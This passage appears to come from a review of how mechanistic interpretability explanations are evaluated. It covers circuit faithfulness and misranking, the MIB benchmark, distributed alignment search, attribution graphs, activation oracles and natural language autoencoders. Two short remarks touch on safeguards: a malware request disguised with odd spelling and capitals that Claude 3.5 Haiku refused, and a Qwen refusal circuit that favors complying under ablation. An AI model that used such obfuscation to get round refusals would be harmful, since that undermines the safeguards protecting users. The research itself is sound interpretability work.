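These structural differences had little effect on performance. Across all five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from its own band was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on the sample it came from. The team also took the core shared by all five conditions and added the connections unique to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the added connections were useful for words of any frequency.

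As a check, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two different rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure correctly detected two mechanisms. The null result for word frequency therefore probably did not arise because the tests miss real differences. But the circuits were not always interchangeable between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. The team attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

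Accuracy here also depended on whether the test kept whole components or single connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, instead of only the selected ones, raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit scored this way includes many connections that the search had removed. In Miller and colleagues' test of the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, testing single connections had raised the score. Because the effect can go in either direction, readers cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

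If several circuits work equally well, low overlap between two of them does not prove that they use different mechanisms. High overlap can also be misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had fixed 75% of the weights at zero, and listed the ten most important attention heads in each circuit.

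On proofs that both models got right, the two models' lists of heads had an average overlap of 0.666, about what two lists of ten heads would have if they shared eight. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same ones for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

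Other results in the same study were more robust. The researchers ranked models that had started reinforcement learning from different earlier versions by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same across two ways of extracting each kind of circuit. In the sparse model, they also ablated the components that appeared in circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in circuits for the single rules involved. Accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. A claim about what these components do together can therefore be more robust than a claim about exactly which heads two models share.

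Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the kind of circuit, the extraction method, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline, and whether they compared heads or connections. These details take little space, and the tie-breaking rule alone accounted for almost all the overlap between heads.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Given the findings so far, faithfulness could still be a rough but usable guide for choosing between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and counted how often *misranking* occurred, meaning that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

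Their faithfulness score measured how close the circuit's next-token probabilities were to the model's. For the comparison on new prompts, they usually counted how often the circuit and the model gave the same answer. The tests covered four tasks with published circuits, including the indirect-object task, and ten artificial models with known mechanisms.

On the four published tasks, the team ran four automated search methods, up to 30 times each, and compared the circuits that each method found:

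| Search method | Misranked pairs, resample ablation | Average loss in those pairs | Misranked pairs, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

The third column shows how much less accurate the preferred circuit was, in percentage points. With resampling, faithfulness misranked circuits much less often than chance would, and its mistakes were usually small. With zero ablation, it did not do much better than chance, and its mistakes could be much larger. When the researchers altered a published circuit for comparing years and scored the variants with zero ablation, faithfulness misranked 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 percentage points in accuracy.

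Some of the misranking comes from comparing two different measures. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 80% and 20%. The first is much closer to the model's probabilities but picks the wrong name, while the second picks the right name but is far too confident. Geng and colleagues would count the second as better, although many researchers would choose the first. This objection is weaker for the larger losses, because they mean that the preferred circuit gave different answers on many prompts.

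Geng and colleagues propose a deeper cause. The components in a circuit still receive input from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces it with unusual input. A circuit may score well because it works under these artificial conditions, even if it poorly explains how the model normally works. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, a restoration that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

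These results show that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. They are weaker evidence that altered signals caused most of the original mistakes, because the team tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to succeed. A similar search might also reverse many correct rankings. The team's standard for which circuit is better is also imperfect, because it relies on resample ablation and a circuit can give the right answers through a different mechanism.

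The same measurements can also check published circuits. The 2022 indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99% of new prompts that all had the names in one order. A published circuit for completing Python documentation matched its model only 34% of the time, and three of the four search methods found circuits of the same size that did better on average.

### Running several tests together

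Since no single score is reliable, researchers increasingly combine several. Four tests are common, and each can miss something:

| Test | What researchers do | How a poor explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model | The circuit contains one essential part and many irrelevant ones |
| Specificity | Compare the circuit with random ones of the same size | Random connections rarely form a working path, so they are easy to beat |
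| Stability | Repeat the search with other data or seeds | Large circuits overlap a good deal by chance |
| Transfer | Test the circuit on related inputs without a new search | The circuit includes so much of the model that it works on almost anything |

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used the first two and also compared the results with earlier findings. Khadka trained a program to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven behaviors it had not been trained on. Ablating the circuits reduced each behavior to about zero, and random circuits of the same size failed completely. For the six behaviors with known components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components identified in earlier research. This comparison is the most informative of the three checks, but it requires that someone has already studied the behavior.

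A circuit can be necessary and specific without being the only good one. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, every one of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random circuits of its size, and ablating any of them reduced accuracy to almost zero. Yet two circuits from the same kind of text could differ in more than half of their connections.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that runs six checks on the same circuit. Two of them measure faithfulness, and the other four cover stability, robustness to changes in the prompts, comparison with simple baselines, and transfer to a related task. The "patching" version of faithfulness replaces signals from outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, while the "ablation" version removes them, in the main tests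 by setting them to zero.

The patching and ablation scores often disagreed. The team extracted one circuit for each of two tasks in each of six models, including GPT-2 small, Llama and Gemma. All 12 circuits scored at least 0.91 on patching, but their ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. A circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model recovered 85% of the refusal behavior under patching. Under ablation, the score reversed and the isolated circuit favored complying. Someone who saw only the patching score could conclude that the circuit was enough to produce refusals.

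Some of the high scores are less impressive given the size of the circuits. The indirect-object circuit for Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.00 on patching, but it contained 371 of the model's 528 components (70%). Its stability score, the average overlap between circuits from three samples of data, was 0.83. Two random selections of 371 components would have an expected overlap of about 0.54, which is the baseline for judging stability.

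Tests of faithfulness and tests of whether a method recovers known components can also disagree. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a search method called CD-T scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation. Yet none of its 15 highest-ranked components were heads from Wang and colleagues' account, and 12 were MLPs, which that account left out. The scores don't show whether the method found a different part of the same mechanism or ranked the components badly.

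Seth and colleagues also tested whether faithful circuits were useful for pruning, or removing unimportant parts to make a model smaller. They ranked the components of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with ten methods and removed the lowest-ranked 30%. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result is for one model and one task, and the correlation changed sign on other tasks. Still, it shows that a method with a high faithfulness score can be a poor guide to which parts can be removed.

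Running more tests also does not make each one less noisy. Seth and colleagues used only three samples of data to measure stability and ran most of their other experiments with a single seed. A difference between two circuits on one of those tests could therefore disappear in a second run.

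## Shared benchmarks for circuits and causal variables

Papers that introduce a new method for finding circuits usually compare it with older methods on tasks, models and metrics that their authors chose, so scores are hard to compare across papers. Miller and colleagues found that ablation settings vary between studies. The second prompt that researchers patch from also varies, and this can change the task being tested. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the experiment tests whether the circuit makes "Mary" more likely than that random name, not whether it produces "Mary".

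Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) standardized these choices in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. In the circuit track, methods must find the connections a model needs for a task. In the causal-variable track, they must find where a model holds a particular intermediate result, such as the carried digit in a sum.

### Four tasks and five models

| Task | What the model has to do | Approximate number of examples |
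|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 75,000 |
| Multiple choice | Read that a box is brown, then pick "brown" from four colors | 260 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Answer grade-school science questions with four options | 7,500 |

The benchmark includes the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks because many researchers had already studied them, and the other two because hardly anyone had. A method that does well only on the familiar tasks may owe its success to years of tuning on them.

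Four of the five models are ordinary: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a small model in which the researchers planted a circuit. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small gets the right name 92% of the time but gets none of the additions right, so it has no addition circuit to find.

Every example comes with fixed second prompts for patching. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but to appear on the online leaderboard they must submit results for scoring on hidden test examples. In the indirect-object task, the hidden examples use names and objects that are not in the public data.

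### Scoring circuits of many sizes

Most search methods give every connection an importance score and leave the researcher to choose a cutoff. A lower cutoff gives a larger and usually more faithful circuit, so a comparison at one cutoff can favor either of two methods. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits of ten sizes for each method, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They calculate the normalized faithfulness of each, plot it against size, and measure two areas:

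CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. The team uses two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others want every part that matters, including those that push against the right answer, like the negative heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 at every size and another's have 0.95. The first method scores better on CPR (1.4 versus 0.95) but worse on CMD (0.4 versus 0.05), because its circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does.

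One leading method scored 1.85 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. The two scores must come from different circuits, built from different selections of connections, because an average faithfulness (CPR) of 1.85 implies an average distance from 1 (CMD) of at least 0.85.

The areas also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the connections get half of the weight, and those with less than 1% get a hundredth. A method could find nothing useful below 1% and lose only about 0.01, although people would have the best chance of understanding circuits that small. Random circuits had CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75, which fits this arithmetic. A circuit that recovered nothing until it contained half of the connections and then improved in a straight line would have a CMD of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

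### The leading circuit methods

The most direct way to score a connection is to patch it and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every connection, which is too slow for large models. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the changes at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in each activation. A large change may have a different effect from a very small one, so a refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts.

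The version of EAP-IG that averages over changes to the input did best overall. Its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task in all four ordinary models, and 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama. On the harder science questions, plain EAP did slightly better, with 0.18 compared to 0.22. Methods that learn which connections to keep were competitive but needed more memory. Methods that select whole components did poorly, in part because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections.

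EAP did better with activations from the second prompt than with averages, partly because MIB's tests also replace missing activations with those from the second prompt.

### Models with planted circuits

Nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 or Llama, so CPR and CMD are still proxy metrics. Researchers get around this by building models whose circuits they know. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program directly into transformer weights. The resulting model does exactly what the program specifies, but its weights look very different from those of normally trained models. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of models trained so that swapping activations in chosen components changes the output as a known algorithm predicts, and swapping activations elsewhere has no effect.

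MIB's fifth model is an InterpBench-style model with a known circuit for the indirect-object task planted in it, so the researchers can check importance scores against that circuit. They report the probability that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. A perfect result is 1, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
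|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP, second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Success on the planted circuit did not predict success on GPT-2 small, even though the task was the same. Patching connections one at a time had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, or that it misses how connections work together. CMD may also give good scores to the wrong circuits in GPT-2 small, and one planted model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

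There are more general reasons to doubt that results on planted circuits transfer to naturally trained models. Planted circuits are fairly simple because people design them, while a naturally trained model may have backup components and superposition. Miller and colleagues showed that even in a compiled model, the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation.

### Swapping the carried digit between two sums

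In the causal-variable track, researchers start with an algorithm that the model might be using. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. They then ask whether some part of the model's activations plays the role of the carry.

The test is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which researchers make the same swap in the algorithm and in the model. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with 17 + 25 and 30 + 47:

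1. Run the algorithm on 30 + 47. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run it on 17 + 25, where the carry should be 1, but set the carry to 0. The ones digit is still 2 and the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the algorithm gives 32, not 42.
3. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and record the part of its activations that supposedly holds the carry.
4. Run the model on 17 + 25, replacing that part with the recorded values.
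5. Check whether the model also answers 32.

If the model answers 42, the swap has not changed the carry. If it answers 77, the swap has copied the other sum's whole answer. A good match must also leave the answer alone when it should: swapping in the carry from 38 + 47, which is also 1, should still give 42. The score is called *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs tested

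In the multiple-choice task, the same method can separate two easily confused variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. A model might first determine that the fourth option is correct and then look up its letter. Researchers use a second prompt with different letters and the correct option in a different position. Replacing the original position with the one from the second prompt should make the model give the letter at that new position in the original prompt, while replacing the letter should make it give the correct letter from the second prompt.

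These tests are based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, under which an algorithm correctly describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, which must avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings.

### Distributed alignment search

A carry may not correspond to any particular neuron. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and others developed, therefore looks for directions in the activations. Researchers choose a layer, a token and a number of directions, and start with random directions at right angles to one another. They perform many interchange interventions, swapping only the part of the activation that lies along these directions. After each batch, they adjust the directions, but not the model's weights, to bring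 the model's answers closer to the algorithm's.

For a single direction *u* of length 1, the swap is:

new activation = original + (*u* · source − *u* · original) × *u*

Here "source" is the activation from the second prompt, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8), the original activation is (2, 1) and the source is (5, 0), then the original has a value of 2 along *u* and the source has a value of 3. The swap therefore adds one unit of *u* to the original, which gives (2.6, 1.8). The part of the original at right angles to *u* stays the same.

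DAS needs an algorithm to train against, so unlike SAEs, it can only find variables that someone has already thought of. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that SAEs and the usual form of DAS both treat a feature as a position along a line.

### SAE latents against plain neurons

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives. In three of them, they trained a filter to select the most useful items from the model's neurons, from its principal components, or from the latents of a publicly available SAE. In the fourth, they swapped the entire activation. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

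| Method | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78% | 69% | 52% |
| Neurons | 57% | 64% | 52% |
| Principal components | 65% | 65% | 47% |
| SAE latents | 56% | 64% | 41% |
| Entire activation | 49% | 52% | 35% |

The continent task comes from RAVEL, which SAEBench also uses.

DAS usually won, as expected, since it was the only method that learned its directions from the algorithm. The comparison between latents and neurons is fairer because the same kind of filter selected both. SAE latents were generally no better than neurons and often worse, though in Llama's best layer for continents, latents reached 73% and neurons 69%. Mueller and colleagues note on the project's website that the results for latents also varied a great deal.

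MIB uses "neuron" in an unusual sense, to mean any single number in an activation, and most of these tests used the residual stream. The 2026 arguments for neurons concern units inside the MLPs, so MIB provides little evidence for or against them. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that SAE features are better units of the residual stream than its individual numbers, at least for variables researchers specified in advance.

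The carried digit was the hardest variable. An intervention that did nothing would be right on about 25% of the pairs, since those require no change. Llama's 52% is well above that, but Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success, and they describe Gemma's results as no better than chance. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may represent it in a way that these methods cannot find. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a low score comes from a bad method or a wrong guess about the algorithm.

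### The BlackboxNLP 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track and two methods from one team in the causal-variable track. All the scores came from the hidden test examples.

Mondorf and colleagues had the best CPR scores. They averaged the importance scores from three versions of EAP and a slower method that learns which connections to remove. This raised CPR on the indirect-object task from 2.30, the best earlier score, to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen, and on multiple choice in Qwen from 1.16 to 1.19. They submitted results for only these three combinations of model and task. Since all the scores are above 1, the gains mean that the circuits favor the right answer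 more strongly, not that they resemble the models more closely.

Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection can seem helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another. They recalculated the scores on many resamples and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. The method beat the best earlier CMD score in only two of nine combinations of model and task, by 0.01 each time, though Arad and colleagues call its CMD scores especially strong. On multiple choice in Llama, it did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. Several earlier scores were already 0.03 or below, so there is little room to improve CMD on the easier tasks.

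The gains were larger in the causal-variable track. Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to the training of DAS so it could combine activations in more complicated ways. In Llama, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. On the carried digit, their method scored 53% and ordinary DAS 54%. A simple version of their method did about as well as one with an added MLP.

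Arad and colleagues warn that more controls are needed before anyone can conclude that these features belong to the model. The training procedure may instead have learned to compute the variable.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

DAS is one way to build an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges activations so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own place. Ordinary DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

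The reason is roughly that, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify which inputs the model received, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the model give that answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the model only outputs the result.

Sutter and colleagues then found such maps in practice. They tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task that tracks the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task, and it reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, a complex map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a rotation followed the model's progress much more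 closely.

One reply from defenders of causal abstraction is that the theorem only guarantees that a map exists, and a map that merely memorizes its training data should fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this, since the maps had low accuracy on names that were not in the training data. MIB's hidden indirect-object examples include this check, but the competition's non-linear entries did not cover the indirect-object task.

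Another reply is that researchers should restrict which maps they accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the choice of permitted maps as part of any claim that a system implements an algorithm. There is some justification for linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable shown to be non-linear. However, small recurrent networks do store some sequences non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps could miss real variables. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps in their own experiment but concede that they cannot formally justify this preference.

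### Illusions with linear maps

Restricting the maps only partly solves the problem. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can occur when researchers patch a single direction. That direction may combine two others, one that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and one that is normally inactive but can change the output. Patching the combination changes the answer, so researchers may wrongly conclude that the model uses that direction. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so finding such a component does not show that a result is false.

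Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend the criticism to combinations of two directions that are both active in normal use. Their main example is the absurd rule that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". In a hypothetical activation with two numbers, the first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model ignores it when choosing a verb. The second determines the verb, giving "is" if negative and "are" if positive. Both subjects are singular, so the activation is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

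Swapping either number alone would leave the verb unchanged. But suppose DAS selects the direction halfway between the two, about (0.71, 0.71). Along it, the activation for "man" has a value of about −1.06 and the activation for "woman" about 0.35, a difference of 1.41. Swapping the value from "woman" into "man" adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 0.5), so the model now outputs "are". The model has no rule linking gender to verb number, but the experiment seems to have found a variable that links them.

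The researchers found this kind of false feature in Pythia-1B with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Ordinary rotations had some effect but did not work consistently. The more flexible maps also succeeded on MIB's carried digit in Llama-3.1 8B, which ordinary DAS had failed to find. To check whether Llama used what they had found, the researchers ablated the two dimensions the maps had identified. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Other components might have compensated, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama does not need those dimensions to add.

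Entrants could therefore use this map to greatly improve the score on MIB's hardest variable without finding how Llama carries a digit. Interchange intervention accuracy measures whether a swap can control the answer, so they would need a separate test, such as this ablation, to show that the model normally uses what they swapped.

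## Checking explanations of a single answer

Circuit studies usually explain how a model does a whole task, such as adding two numbers. Someone investigating a released model more often wants to know why it gave one particular answer, and may have no algorithm in mind to test. To explain single answers, researchers have developed attribution graphs, which map the steps behind an answer, and tools that describe an activation's contents in words. Both depend on a second model that researchers train for the purpose, so a mistake in the explanation may come from that model rather than the one being studied.

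### A replacement for the MLPs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced attribution graphs and described how to build them. The method uses a helper model called a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

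Substituting these predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention heads. The simplest test is whether it predicts the same next token as the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, did so on 50% of prompts. The team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. The rate could well be lower for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that Anthropic studied with the same method. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, but its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, against 11.5% for the research model.

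A replacement that picks a different token from the original model half the time cannot explain a particular answer. For each prompt, researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and fixing the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, but it could still reach that output in a different way, and would then respond differently if something changed.

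### Error nodes and the two graph scores

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens, and *error nodes*, which stand for the differences that researchers added back. The strength of a connection is:

connection = activation of the source × weight between source and target

The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace what caused them.

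Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In a simplified and invented graph, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, which activates a "say Austin" feature, which makes the model output "Austin". Suppose that the "Texas" feature, the "say Austin" feature and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous step and 20% from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores:

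- The *completeness score* is the average share of input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Here it is 0.80.
- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the input tokens without meeting an error node. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

In one real graph from the research model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. Graphs from separate transcoders tend to have longer paths, so errors can enter at more points.

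Both scores measure how much of a graph is unexplained, and neither can detect an explanation that is complete but wrong. The cross-layer design may benefit from this. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed that chain into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model builds up the concept step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents it. The shorter graph would then be less accurate, even though it is easier to read and has fewer places for errors.

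The scores also apply to much larger graphs than the ones people read. A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it and count what they remove as error. In one case, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The diagrams in the published case studies are even smaller because the team grouped similar features by hand, and it deliberately did not score these diagrams.

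### From a graph to an intervention

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the first line of a rhyming couplet was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

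To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku itself and added a "green" feature taken from another poem. This changed the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. If the feature had simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active, it should also have worked later in the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the earlier words in the line, so that they led up to "habit" instead.

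The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku can write toward a word chosen in advance, because the test measured the model's actual output and the prediction came from the graph. It does not show how often Haiku plans without an injected word, and the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words or the model had not planned, and the graphs cannot show which. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models.

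### What perturbation tests can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the effects the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72.

Some of this agreement is automatic. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates B, which activates C. In these experiments, the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and change A's contribution to the MLP outputs directly. B's input is a fixed combination of those outputs, so B has to change by roughly the predicted amount. Only the effects on C and on the model's answer test whether the graph describes how the original model works, and the correlation of 0.72 combines these effects with the automatic ones.

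A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

The researchers also had some freedom in choosing how to intervene in the case studies. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they usually reported the layer where the effect was largest. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this freedom by labeling and grouping the features before they measured any effects.

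### Insight on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is a rough judgment by the method's developers, who say their published examples are the successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for open models, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

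Many failures occur because the attention patterns are fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" but not how the model located the earlier mention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as the right answer.

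In other cases the transcoder causes the problem. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, as are many prompts that safety researchers care about.

Readable nodes can have wrong labels too. For addition, the team could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had labeled a feature as covering any sum ending in 5, when it covers only sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a feature labeled "harmful request".

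### Asking a second model about activations

Reading a graph takes time and expertise. An *activation oracle* is meant to be easier to use because it answers questions about activations in plain language. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that an oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers insert activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, where words would normally go, and add a question such as "What language is this text in?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about a million examples each.

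The training questions need known answers, which usually come from the text that produced the activations. This makes a correct answer hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. For example, it could correctly report that a passage contains a lie even if the original model had not detected the lie. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the activation may lack the information or the oracle may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes these two cases and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

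The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about memorable brand names.

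### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method in May 2026 that needs neither questions nor known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that English text takes the place of the list of latents:

1. Researchers record one activation from a middle or late layer of the model.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
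3. The *reconstructor*, a shortened copy of the model, receives only those paragraphs and produces an activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the result is close to the original activation, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, as for SAEs, and the NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some runs drifted into gibberish while the score kept rising. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both parts on the resulting summaries. This step alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training. An NLA may therefore seem to report thoughts partly because it was trained on these imagined examples.

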